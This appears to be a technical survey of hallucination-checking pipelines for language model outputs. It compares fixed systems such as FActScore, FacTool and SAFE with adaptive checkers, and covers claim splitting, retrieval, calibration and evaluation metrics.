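# Fixed and adaptive verification pipelines for detecting hallucinations in language model outputs

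## How hallucination checkers work, and what makes one fixed or adaptive

A hallucination is a statement in a language model's output that is false or unsupported by the source it should be based on. Models write hallucinations as fluently as true statements, so readers can't tell them apart by style. A hallucination checker is a program that judges whether a model's output is true or supported. Many checkers use a language model as the judge, and *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, points out that this judge can hallucinate too.

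Hallucination checkers draw on two lines of research, fact verification and hallucination detection. *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces fact verification to information retrieval and fake news detection. Fact verification compares a text with outside sources, regardless of who or what wrote it. Hallucination detection developed alongside language models and relies mostly on signals that a model produces while generating text.

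What a checker receives varies. The usual unit is the claim, a statement that is either true or false. An atomic claim carries one piece of information, so "Marie Curie discovered polonium and won two Nobel Prizes" holds two of them. Splitting a text into smaller claims, so that each gets its own judgement, is decomposition, and the model that does the judging is the verifier. Xie, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *FIRE*, describe a checker of that name that takes one atomic claim and returns True or False. LEAP, the checker that Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) present in *Can a Small Model Learn to Look Before It Leaps?*, takes a user's question together with the model's response and returns "hallucination" or "not hallucination". Others add a label for claims that the evidence can neither support nor refute, as Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) do in *Stop or Clarify?*

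The number of labels affects what a test measures. Two of the datasets that Xie and colleagues used had four labels, which they reduced to two by counting partially supported claims as true and dropping the "not supported" ones. A checker run on those data is therefore not tested on some of the most awkward cases. The label often comes from a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the claim is false, so it depends on where the user sets the cut-off.

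### Signals from the model, evidence from outside

Su and colleagues write that score as a function, p = D(y, x, F, E), where y is the text, x is the prompt that produced it, F is a set of signals from the model that wrote it, and E is evidence from outside the model. Most detectors from hallucination research use F and rarely use E, while fact verification uses only E.

The simplest model signal is the probability that the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) of its answer. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) describes the reasoning that a higher probability means the model is more certain. Other methods ask the model the same question several times and measure how much its answers agree. Semantic entropy groups the sampled answers by meaning and computes H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If a model is asked for Australia's capital ten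 times and answers Canberra five times and Sydney five times, the entropy is 0.69, which suggests that it is guessing. If it gives the same answer all ten times, the entropy is 0 even when that answer is Sydney, so the measure misses errors that the model repeats consistently.

Model signals fail when a model is confidently wrong, and Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how badly in *Too Consistent to Detect*. For every wrong answer, they drew fifteen more samples and separated out the errors where all fifteen meant the same as the original. They scored detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a right one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On science questions for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, semantic entropy scored 0.88 on errors that varied between samples but 0.46 on consistent errors. Classifiers that read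 the model's internal states dropped less, from 0.92 to 0.79. Larger models made far fewer of the varying errors but not of the consistent ones. The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters and is now old, so the trend may not carry over to current systems, but nothing in the method suggests that consistent errors would become easier to detect.

In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) gave two versions of Llama 3 8B a multiple-choice question about a pregnant patient with possible Lyme disease and shuffled the order of the options. The base version changed its answer with the order, while the instruction-tuned version kept choosing tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy. A detector that looks for inconsistent answers would flag the base version and pass the other. Ganesh and colleagues found more broadly that such detectors pick up consistency rather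 than correctness. A second model can help somewhat, since models tend not to share their consistent mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong.

Outside evidence avoids the problem because it does not depend on how sure the model was. The checker searches the web or a document collection, a step called retrieval, and the verifier compares the claim with the results. Some verifiers are general language models, and others are natural language inference (NLI) models, which score whether one text entails or contradicts another.

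Checkers that search for evidence can also fail when the search misses the relevant passage. In one example from Su and colleagues, a checker without that passage rejected the true answer that Taylor Momsen played Cindy Lou Who in the 2000 *Grinch* film, then accepted it once retrieval found the right page. The first verdict was a false alarm (rejecting a true claim). In another of their examples, missing evidence led to a missed hallucination (accepting a false claim).

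A checker can fail even when it retrieves the right evidence. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) followed the evidence for 293 claims through a checker with a 9-billion-parameter model. They first gave it tiny document stores in which almost any search would succeed. It still answered "not enough information" on 34 claims that had a definite answer. The verifier already had the complete evidence for 33 of these, so another search could not fix those errors. Of those 33, the verifier abstained on 15, and the system's validation rules overturned a definite verdict on the other 18.

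Neither source is consistently better. When Su and colleagues tested both kinds of method on the same answers, methods using model signals did best on four of six question sets for Llama 3.1 8B, while each kind did best on half the sets for Qwen2.5-14B. When a method failed, a method of the other kind was right about 63% of the time, compared with about 50% for another method of the same kind. This is a reason to use both kinds, or to choose between them for each claim.

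### What may vary

A fixed pipeline follows the same steps in the same order for every claim. It splits the text into claims, searches a preset number of times for each one, and then judges it. Only the wording of the queries varies with the claim. An adaptive pipeline chooses at least one step based on the claim or on what it has found so far.

A checker can adapt in several ways. It can vary how finely it splits text, leaving a simple sentence whole and breaking up a complex one. It can skip the search when the verifier's parametric knowledge (what a model can recall from training, without retrieval) is enough. It can stop after one search or run as many as five. It can also choose the plan or the detector, using a calculator for a sum, a search engine for a date, and a low-compute sampling test when that is enough.

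A checker can be adaptive in one of these respects and fixed in all the others, which is why researchers disagree about which checkers count as adaptive. FIRE answers if it is confident and otherwise searches again, up to a limit. Xie and colleagues present this as flexible and criticize SAFE, an earlier checker that also searches in several rounds, for its "predetermined fixed number of searches". Bao and colleagues later grouped FIRE with SAFE and wrote that all the methods in that group "adhere to a fixed verification strategy". Dong and colleagues count FIRE among the active methods, and Pavlíček and colleagues discuss it under iterative, adaptive and agentic search.

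FIRE is adaptive by the definition above because it varies whether to search and when to stop. It looks fixed next to LEAP, which draws up a plan for each claim, because FIRE puts every claim through the same loop with the same search tool. An experiment in which LEAP beats FIRE therefore compares two adaptive checkers that adapt different things, and does not show that adaptive pipelines outperform fixed ones in general.

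### When another search pays

An adaptive checker most often bases its choices on confidence, its estimate of the probability that its verdict is right. The basic rule compares the expected loss from stopping now with the resources that further checking would use.

Say a wrong verdict costs 10 and a search costs 1. A checker that holds its verdict at 95% has an expected loss of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 if it stops. Even a search that always put the verdict right would save only 0.5, so no search pays. At 80% the expected loss is 2. A search that repaired exactly half of the errors would save 1 and break even, so a search pays only if it repairs more than half. In general, with L for the cost of a wrong verdict, c for the cost of a search, p for the confidence and r for the share of errors that the search repairs, searching pays when

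r × (1 − p) × L > c.

The share r has to be a net figure, because a search can also turn a correct verdict into a wrong one. The verifier reads a limited number of passages, and Pavlíček and colleagues note that a new passage can push out one that the verdict needed. Confidence alone is not enough to estimate r. A low-confidence claim is still a poor candidate for a search if no useful evidence exists about it.

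If the search were perfect (r = 1), the rule would reduce to a single threshold, with a search whenever confidence is below 1 − c/L, here 90%. Chow published a rule of this form in 1970 for classifiers that may decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which declining carries a penalty of 0.2 and the classifier answers only when its confidence is above 80%. Whether it answers depends only on which side of the threshold its confidence falls.

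Errors in confidence do damage when they lead the checker to make the wrong choice between stopping and searching. A checker that states 95% confidence and is right 92% of the time is still correct to stop. If it is right only 75% of the time, the true expected loss is 2.5, and a search is worthwhile if it repairs more than 40% of the errors. The rule would still stop, because it relies on the stated 95%.

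Calibration is the match between confidence and actual accuracy. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between the two. Gaps in practice can be larger than in this example. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) asked a model for its verbal confidence, the estimate it states in words or figures, on PopQA, a set of questions about little-known facts. The ECE was 0.618, or about 62 percentage points. They then used separate questions to fit a curve that maps each stated value to the accuracy observed at that value, and the ECE dropped to 0.029. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) reports an ECE of 23.5 points for the verbal confidence of Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro when checking scientific claims, and finds verbal confidence systematically too high. Raw verbal confidence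 is therefore a bad input to the rule, but a simple correction may make it usable where someone has labelled examples of the same kind of claim.

Ding and colleagues use a version of the rule in which retrieval reduces the reward. Their model should retrieve when its accuracy with retrieval, multiplied by a discount factor, is at least its accuracy without. For instance, if accuracy with retrieval is 90% and the discount factor is 0.9, the model should retrieve whenever its accuracy without retrieval is 81% or lower.

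A capable model may not compare the expected scores of its options unprompted. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which seven open models could either answer a multiple-choice question themselves or give up points to consult an expert. In the harshest condition, a correct expert answer earned at most −0.5 points, while a wrong independent answer earned 0. The models still consulted the expert on 20.8% to 94.1% of trials. In a separate task with eight models, an outside rule that chose between the same candidate answers by expected score earned 0.18 to 0.27 points more per question than the models' own choices.

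You and colleagues also tried a cruder rule, which replaced the model's confidence on each question with its overall accuracy on a development set. It did as well or very slightly better, so the gain in that last result came from doing the arithmetic outside the model, and confidence about the particular question added nothing. The test used quiz questions rather than claims to check, so the finding may not transfer. Still, researchers should run a similar control before attributing a gain to a checker's claim-by-claim confidence.

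### Scoring a checker

The ten invented verdicts below show how the usual metrics work and how they can mislead. Five of the claims are false. The score is the checker's estimated probability that a claim is false, and the checker flags any claim that scores above 0.5.

| Claim | Truth | Score | Verdict | Confidence in verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | false | 0.9 | hallucination | 90% |
| B | false | 0.9 | hallucination | 90% |
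| C | false | 0.6 | hallucination | 60% |
| D | false | 0.4 | true | 60% |
| E | false | 0.1 | true | 90% |
| F | true | 0.6 | hallucination | 60% |
| G | true | 0.4 | true | 60% |
| H | true | 0.1 | true | 90% |
| I | true | 0.1 | true | 90% |
| J | true | 0.1 | true | 90% |

The checker was right on seven of the ten claims, an accuracy of 70%. Three of the four claims it flagged were false, so its precision for the label "hallucination" is 0.75. It caught three of the five false claims, so its recall is 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, also write it in counts, as 2tp / (2tp + fp + fn), where tp is the number of hallucinations caught, fp the false alarms and fn the missed hallucinations. Here that is 6/9, or 0.67. The same formula for the label "true" gives 8/11, or 0.73. Macro-F1,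 the average of the two F1 scores, is 0.70.

A rule that labels every claim a hallucination, regardless of its content, has 50% accuracy on this balanced test. Its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.67, the same as that of the checker that was right seven times out of ten. Macro-F1 distinguishes the two because the rule scores 0 on the label "true", which lowers its average to 0.33.

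Lipton and colleagues prove that a classifier with no information maximises its expected F1 by calling everything positive. If "hallucination" is the positive label and a share b of the claims is false, that expected F1 is about 2b / (1 + b). Bao and colleagues tested LEAP on sets where between 44% and 55% of the items were hallucinations. Flagging every item in such sets would give an F1 between 0.61 and 0.71, so a checker that scored 0.75 would be only 0.04 to 0.14 better.

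Giving every claim the same label scores even higher when most claims have that label and the score is calculated for it. Factcheck-Bench, one of the datasets Xie and colleagues used, has 472 true claims and 159 false ones after their processing. Answering "true" every time gets 75% accuracy and an F1 of 0.86 on the "true" label, but catches no hallucinations. BingCheck originally had 3,581 true claims and 42 false ones, so the same answer would have been right 98.8% of the time. Xie and colleagues cut the true claims to 100 and included always-true and always-false baselines in their comparisons.

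AUROC does not depend on a cut-off. It is the share of pairs, each made up of one false claim and one true claim, in which the false claim has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. The claims in the table form 25 such pairs, and the total is 19.5, so the AUROC is 0.78. Su and colleagues prefer AUROC because it measures how well a method ranks claims, whatever threshold a user might later choose. It does not measure whether the scores can be trusted as probabilities.

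Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a checker's confidence is from its accuracy. For example, a checker might give six verdicts with 90% confidence and get five right, a gap of about 7 percentage points. It might give four more with 60% confidence and get two right, a gap of 10 points. Weighting each gap by its share of the verdicts gives an ECE of 0.08. Real evaluations group verdicts by ranges of confidence instead of exact values.

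A checker can also have a low ECE when its confidence doesn't distinguish correct verdicts from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a model which always states its overall accuracy has an ECE of zero. If the checker above attached 70% to all ten of its verdicts, it would be perfectly calibrated, but claim E, the false one that it accepted at 90%, would have the same confidence as claim H. If the costs and the chance of repair were also the same for every claim, the expected-loss rule would run a search for every claim or for none, as a fixed pipeline does.

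## FActScore, FacTool and SAFE: the fixed pipeline step by step

Most adaptive checkers modify a procedure that three earlier systems established. FActScore (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) measures what share of a model-written biography Wikipedia supports. FacTool (Chern, Chern and colleagues, 2023) checks question answering, code, maths and literature reviews. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator; Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses Google to check long answers on topics beyond biography. All three follow the usual fixed steps and then combine the verdicts into a result for the whole text. They differ mostly in where they look for evidence and how often.

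| | FActScore | FacTool | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | the Wikipedia page on the topic | Google, Google Scholar or Python, depending on the task | Google |
| Search for each claim | five passages from the page | two queries, written together (for questions) | five queries, written one after another |
| Verdict on a claim | supported or not supported | true or false | supported, not supported or irrelevant |
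| Result for the text | share of claims supported | false if any claim is false | number of claims with each verdict |

FacTool's choice of tool depends on the task, but it isn't adaptive because its designers matched tools to tasks in advance. FacTool sends every claim in an answer to a factual question to Google, and every citation in a literature review to Google Scholar.

### One answer through the pipeline

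Suppose a user asks a model about Canberra and gets this answer:

> Canberra is the capital of Australia. Its winning design, by Walter Burley Griffin, was entry number 29. Sydney and Melbourne became rivals because Canberra was made the capital. It is a lovely place to visit.

The first sentence is easy to check. The second is true but obscure. The third makes a causal claim that is false, because the rivalry is older than Canberra and is the usual explanation for why Australia built a new capital. The fourth is an opinion.

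**Splitting.** FActScore divides the text into sentences and prompts a language model to break each one into atomic claims. The second sentence might give "Griffin designed Canberra", "Griffin's design won" and "Griffin's design was entry number 29". The third might give "Sydney and Melbourne are rivals" and "Canberra was made the capital", without the causal link between them. There is no single correct way to split a sentence. When Min and colleagues had people revise the model's claims, the revisers split claims further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%.

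Each claim has to make sense on its own. In "its winning design", for example, "its" is unclear without the previous sentence. FacTool resolves such references in the prompt that extracts the claims, while SAFE does so in a separate step. Some references are harder to resolve than pronouns. *Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an answer about Canada that says Elizabeth II was queen of 15 "other" realms. To make this claim clear on its own, the checker has to rewrite it as 16 realms, including Canada.

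**Dropping what can't be checked.** This step should remove the opinion about Canberra. FacTool extracts only claims that a person could verify. SAFE removes claims unrelated to the user's question, so it might keep the opinion. FActScore's automatic version has no such filter, which matters less for biographies because they consist mostly of checkable statements. Filters can also drop claims that need checking. In a test by Wang and colleagues, ChatGPT wrongly marked 46 of 277 sentences with factual content as not worth checking, so any false claims in those sentences would never reach the verifier.

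**Searching and judging.** FActScore retrieves five passages from the topic's Wikipedia page, adds the claim and the question "True or False?", and compares the probabilities a language model assigns to the two answers. FacTool writes both of its queries before it receives any results, then has a language model reason about the snippets Google returns. SAFE can use the results of one search to word the next query, but the number of searches is fixed.

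Almost any search finds evidence for "Canberra is the capital of Australia". SAFE still runs all five searches, although the verifier model could very likely have judged the claim correctly without them.

The entry number is harder to check. If the Wikipedia page on Canberra omits it, FActScore raises a false alarm by marking the claim as unsupported. Min and colleagues took 30 claims about little-known people that Wikipedia did not support and searched the whole web for evidence. They found support for three, including one about a memoir listed on Google Books. FacTool and SAFE can reach such sources, but FacTool stops after two queries even if neither finds the evidence. In a study by Wang and colleagues, annotators could not settle 222 of 661 claims from the evidence that a Google-based system had collected. After searching by hand, they found that 125 of the 222 were true.

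The check on the causal claim can fail before any search starts. If the splitter drops the "because", both remaining claims are true and the false sentence passes. If the splitter keeps the sentence whole, a passage on Canberra's history could expose the error, but only if the verifier compares the direction of cause and effect as well as the events. *Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) uses explicit rules to compare how events are related in the claim and in the evidence, where the possible relations are cause, enable, intend and prevent.

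Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) tested this weakness on a larger scale in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*. They took summaries of books and television episodes, broke them into events, and had a model retell the same events in a misleading order. FActScore's AUROC for telling the true summaries from the distorted ones was 0.50, no better than guessing. The same model, GPT-4o-mini, reached 0.64 when it judged each text whole, which is still poor, so judging the whole text at once is only a partial remedy.

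### From verdicts to a score

FActScore gives a text y the share of its claims that the source supports. If A is the list of claims and C is the source, then

f(y) = (1/|A|) × Σ 1[a is supported by C],

where the sum runs over every claim a in A, and the bracket counts 1 for a supported claim and 0 otherwise. The FActScore of a model is the average of f(y) over the prompts that it answers. Refusals don't count, so a model can raise its score by declining the hard prompts.

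The Canberra answer has six claims, not counting the opinion. If Wikipedia supports all but the entry number, the score is 5/6, or 83%. But the claim FActScore rejects is true, and two of the five it accepts come from the answer's only false sentence.

The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues state these assumptions, and they chose biographies and Wikipedia because the two come fairly close to meeting them. Even there, about 70% of the annotator disagreements they examined came from claims that were open to interpretation.

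A stricter rule passes a text only if every claim passes. FacTool rejects a maths solution if any calculation in it is wrong, and the FacTool paper labels whole answers to factual questions the same way. This rule correctly rejects the Canberra answer, which contains a falsehood, but it does so because of the entry number rather than that falsehood. The rule is still used in *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026), where one unfaithful claim is enough to flag an answer. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses a similar rule in training, where a model gets a reward of 1 only if the checker finds no contradiction with the evidence.

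The strict rule suits someone about to publish a text, who needs to know whether anything in it is false. It is less useful for comparing two models, because it could give both a zero even if one is 90% right and the other 10% right.

Neither rule penalises a model for saying very little. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), a successor to FActScore and SAFE, extracts only verifiable claims and also measures coverage. Precision is the share of claims that are supported, and recall is min(S/K, 1), where S is the number of supported claims and K is the expected number. The final score is the F1 of the two. If K is 20, an answer with three claims, all supported, has perfect precision but scores 0.26, while an answer with 24 supported claims out of 30 scores 0.89.

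### How well the verdicts matched human labels

Min and colleagues paid fact-checkers to label biographies of 183 people written by three systems. The human scores were 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which used a search engine. For each system, the best automatic version came within 2 points of the human score, but no single version was best for all three. One version, which combined a small Llama model with a second test, was off by 1.4 points on InstructGPT, 0.4 on ChatGPT and 9.9 on PerplexityAI.

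The total can also be close even when individual verdicts are wrong, because false alarms and missed hallucinations cancel out. On ChatGPT's biographies, the Llama version was off by only 0.4 points, but its F1 at finding unsupported claims was 0.71, compared with 0.58 for flagging every claim. A version with ChatGPT as the verifier was off by 6.8 points but had an F1 of 0.80. The Llama version is better for ranking models, and the ChatGPT version is better for finding the errors in a particular text.

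Chern and colleagues tested FacTool on 50 ChatGPT answers to factual questions, which contained 233 claims. With GPT-4 as the verifier, FacTool judged 84% of the claims and 78% of the answers correctly. The gain on claims is modest, since GPT-4 without search judged 80% of them correctly and calling every claim true would have been right 76% of the time. With the weaker ChatGPT as the verifier, FacTool scored 74%, slightly below the 76% ChatGPT scored from memory, mostly because ChatGPT reasoned badly about adequate evidence.

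For citations, however, FacTool with GPT-4 judged 98% correctly, compared with 45% for the better GPT-4 baseline without search. It is hard to recall whether a paper with a given title, year and authors exists but easy to look it up, so the benefit of searching depends heavily on the kind of claim.

Later researchers have tested individual steps of SAFE. Annotators for *VeriFact* (2025) judged 12.7% of the claims that SAFE extracted to be incomplete, and found that it missed an average of 1.24 facts per answer. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) found that SAFE agreed with human annotators less often than a checker that issues one query and reads the top five results carefully. In one case, repetitive snippets from SAFE's five searches led it to accept the false claim that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy Award nominations.

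These tests mostly score a final result. To find which step had failed, Wang and colleagues labelled 94 ChatGPT answers at eight stages: splitting, making claims self-contained, choosing what to check, collecting evidence, judging each passage, deciding if the claim is true, correcting it, and rewriting the answer. The answers contained 678 claims, 661 of them worth checking. The best verifier was their own Factcheck-GPT, which combined Google with GPT-4. Its F1 on false claims was 0.63, with a recall of 0.80 and a precision of 0.52, so nearly half of the claims it flagged as false were true. Verifiers built on GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model reached an F1 of at most 0.47, and labelling every claim false would have scored 0.33.

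### What has extended or replaced them

All of these figures come from old models and are mainly of historical interest, but the procedure is still in use. *OpenFActScore* (2025) rebuilds FActScore with open models, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs VeriScore on GPT-5. *VeriFastScore* (2025) trains a single model to extract and verify all the claims in roughly one pass, which saves time but leaves fewer intermediate results to inspect. FaStFact, one of four checkers used in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), keeps the old structure but makes one step adaptive by accepting its own verdict without a search when its confidence exceeds 0.995.

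The procedure does badly on harder material. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers, each using GPT-4.1, on claims from long research reports written by AI agents. SAFE was right 55.9% of the time, Factcheck-GPT 55.0% and VeriScore 52.5%. About 60% of the claims were supported, so calling every claim supported would have been right more often than any of the three. *DeepFact*'s own agent, which reads whole documents and asks follow-up questions about them, was right 83.4% of the time and cost $1.16 per claim.

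Adaptive stopping alone doesn't explain that gap, since FIRE, which decides when to stop searching, scored 58.5%. Like SAFE, FIRE reads search snippets, and Huang and colleagues attribute the low scores to evidence for such claims often being spread across a document. Snippet-based checkers then tend to answer "unsupported" because they find no evidence.

### The case for fixed steps

A fixed pipeline is easy to audit. For each claim, it can store the original sentence, the rewritten claim, the queries, the passages and the verdict. Someone who disputes a verdict can see whether the search missed the right page or the verifier misread it. An adaptive checker can keep the same log, but each choice it makes could also be wrong. If it skipped the search, the auditor also has to work out whether its confidence was justified, and may have no passage to check.

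This makes it possible to locate errors in bulk. When Min and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts from their best verifier, the retrieved passages lacked direct evidence in 70% of cases. Other passages distracted the verifier in another 17%, and it misjudged the right passage in only 3%. Better retrieval would clearly have helped that system more than a better judge.

Fixed steps also make comparisons fairer because every text goes through the same test. Min and colleagues scored 6,500 biographies written by twelve models and by people, and the scores from two versions of their checker had a correlation of 0.99. If the checker had searched only when its confidence was low, a model whose errors sounded plausible might have been checked less thoroughly than one whose errors sounded odd, and this would have distorted the ranking.

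But fixed steps alone don't make a run repeatable. FActScore used a copy of Wikipedia from April 2023, which anyone can use again, but Google's results change over time, as *PASS-FC* (2025) points out. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods of training models to be more factual. Changing the evidence source, the judge or the value of K affected the scores more than any of the training methods did. Removing supported claims that were irrelevant to the prompt lowered precision by another 4 to 15 points. Researchers therefore need to hold all of these constant to attribute a difference in scores to the model under test.

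Speed is another advantage, because no claim has to wait for the verdict on another and a checker can process them all at once. FacTool can also send both queries for a claim together, while SAFE has to run its five one after another. The number of searches is also known in advance. ChatGPT's biographies averaged about 35 claims, so checking one at five searches per claim takes about 175 searches, even if most of the claims are trivial.

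### How errors compound

Suppose a checker judges each claim correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent. The probability that it gets all ten claims in a text right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For 35 claims, the probability is about 17%. To get all ten right 90% of the time, the checker would need to judge each claim correctly about 99% of the time.

Earlier steps add their own errors, and *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) notes that mistakes in splitting can lead to a wrong final verdict. If splitting, retrieval and judging each succeed 95% of the time, and a claim needs all three, the checker handles one claim correctly 86% of the time and all of ten claims correctly 21% of the time.

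The effect on the result depends on the aggregation rule. If a text contains ten true claims and the checker wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, a rule that every claim must pass will reject the text 40% of the time. If one of the ten claims is false and the checker has a 5% chance of missing it, the text passes only when the checker misses that claim and raises no false alarm on the other nine, which happens about 3% of the time. The strict rule therefore produces many false alarms and few missed hallucinations, and some of its correct rejections happen only because the checker wrongly flagged a true claim. In FActScore's average, errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

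FacTool classified 84% of claims correctly, and the answers to factual questions that it checked had 4.7 claims on average. If its errors were independent, it would classify every claim in such an answer correctly about 45% of the time. Its accuracy on whole answers was higher, at 78%, partly because an answer with a false claim can get the right label even when some verdicts are wrong. Errors may also have clustered in a few answers.

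On maths, FacTool judged 98% of the calculations correctly but only 78% of the solutions. It checked the arithmetic but not the reasoning between the steps, so it could miss a wrong solution even when it judged every calculation correctly. In one problem, every second glass was cheaper, but ChatGPT used the full price for all of them. The multiplication was correct, so FacTool passed the solution.

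Claims are often not independent. Those about the same person tend to rely on the same page, so a checker that retrieves a namesake's page can get most of them wrong. A biased verifier can also repeat a mistake across claims. One that Min and colleagues tested accepted that the architect Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of his name, although a passage described him as Canadian, and it would be likely to make the same mistake with other names. Claims can also depend on each other in meaning. If a biography falsely states that someone appeared in a particular television show, the next claim, that this is a television show, may be true but no longer belongs in the biography.

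When a verifier's errors cluster in the same texts, more texts get entirely correct verdicts, but each of the others contains more errors on average. For ten verdicts that are each right 95% of the time, the probability that all ten are right ranges from 50%, if no two errors ever occur together, to 95%, if the errors always occur together. Clustering also makes a second opinion from the same verifier less useful.

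Claims also differ in difficulty, which average accuracy doesn't show. If a checker is right 99% of the time on each of nine easy claims and 59% of the time on one obscure claim, its average accuracy is 95%. If its errors are independent, it gets all ten right 54% of the time. Raising its accuracy on the obscure claim to 99% would increase that to 90%, while making it perfect on the nine easy claims would increase it only to 59%. A fixed pipeline runs the same number of searches for every claim.

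## Experiments on where splitting claims helps and where it fails

Splitting a claim gives the verifier simpler questions, but it requires more searches and produces more verdicts to combine. Experiments comparing split and unsplit claims have produced conflicting results on whether splitting is worthwhile, partly because they use different verifiers, evidence and rules for combining verdicts.

An early test in *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024), which introduced a family of small verifiers, is now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 checked sentences from ten datasets against accompanying documents, first whole and then split into atomic claims, usually two to four, all of which had to pass. Splitting raised its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported claims) from 75.3% to 75.6% and the cost from $107 to $212. According to the paper, splitting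 multiplies the cost by two to four, depending on the dataset.

Splitting left the average flat, but individual results changed in both directions. GPT-4 gained 5.6 points on one set of answers to search queries and lost 2.8 on WiCE, a set of sentences from Wikipedia. Among seven small verifiers, the changes ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 1.2. The documents came with the claims, so the test did not cover retrieval, where *MiniCheck* accepts that splitting may still be necessary.

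### Weak and strong verifiers

In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) ran a larger comparison that included retrieval. They used the splitting prompts from FActScore, VeriScore and WiCE with three verifiers: the older, small model AlignScore, a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, and GPT-4o-mini. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent, with the range across the three prompts.

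| Texts | Verifier | Unsplit | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE (Wikipedia claims, 34 tokens on average) | AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2–56.9 |
| | MiniCheck | 80.0 | 71.1–76.8 |
| FELM (ChatGPT answers, 67 tokens) | AlignScore | 50.9 | 51.0–56.1 |
| | MiniCheck | 56.8 | 56.3–59.0 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 57.9–67.3 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting generally helps weak verifiers and tends to hurt strong ones. The clearest support comes from MiniCheck, which did well on WiCE without splitting and lost 3 to 9 points with it. AlignScore's gains are less impressive, since it never scored above 57% and always giving the same answer scores 50%.

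MiniCheck's gain on FELM looks much larger in F1, which rises from 48 to about 68. Most of that gain comes from MiniCheck accepting more answers. Splitting raised the share of supported answers it accepted from 38% to between 77% and 81%, but it also accepted more of the unsupported ones. Accepting every answer would give an F1 of 70, since 99 of the 184 answers are supported.

Splitting can also make one verifier stricter and another more lenient. FActScore's prompt split Bing Chat answers, which averaged 352 tokens, into about 58 claims each. After splitting, GPT-4o-mini accepted 17% of the supported answers, down from 84%, while MiniCheck accepted 87%, up from 23%. Both then had a balanced accuracy of about 50%, no better than guessing.

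The rule for combining scores may explain part of this. Hu and colleagues took the harmonic mean of the claims' scores and accepted an answer if the result was above 0.5. If nine claims score 1 and a tenth scores 0.1, the mean is 0.53 and the answer passes, but if the tenth scores 0.05, the mean is 0.34 and the answer fails. Even with 58 claims, an answer fails if one scores below about 0.017 and the rest score 1. When a verifier gives extreme scores, this rule is therefore close to requiring every claim to pass, so one false alarm can reject the whole answer.

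### Errors that splitting introduces

Hu and colleagues also found four kinds of error in cases where the verifier was right about the whole text but wrong after the split.

| Error | Original text | After splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted context | France cancelled 183 Pakistanis' visas because Imran Khan had criticised President Macron | France cancelled the visas, with no reason given |
| Ambiguity | Robert Koch discovered the bacterium that causes tuberculosis in 1882 | "The bacterium was discovered in 1882" |
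| Over-decomposition | An answer about problems with the Su-57 fighter jet, which opens with a disclaimer | A long list of claims, including "I am an AI language model" |
| Altered meaning | Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal founded the World Bank | Marcos did not found the World Bank, and neither did Rizal |

The altered claim is especially dangerous because the splitting model corrected the falsehood. A good verifier would accept the resulting claims, and the checker would miss the hallucination.

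FActScore's prompt over-decomposed far more often, while VeriScore's prompt, which keeps only verifiable claims, more often left out context. These counts come from GPT-4o, which agreed with human judgements on 83% of a sample of 100 splits.

When Hu and colleagues had a model find and repair errors in FActScore's splits, GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy on FELM rose from 57.9% to 67.0%. It had scored 65.3% without any splitting, so most of the gain only recovered accuracy that splitting had lost. The repair prompt also let the model leave a text unsplit, which makes the repair a simple adaptive step. Some of the improvement may therefore come from texts that the model decided not to split.

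### How many claims to make

Hu and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between easier questions and added noise. Let A(k) be the verifier's accuracy on a text of complexity k, where kₒ is the complexity of the original and k_d that of the average piece. Let eᵣ be the probability that retrieval fails for the unsplit text, and E the combined probability of an error from splitting or from the several retrievals that follow. The gain from splitting is then

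A(k_d) × (1 − E) − A(kₒ) × (1 − eᵣ).

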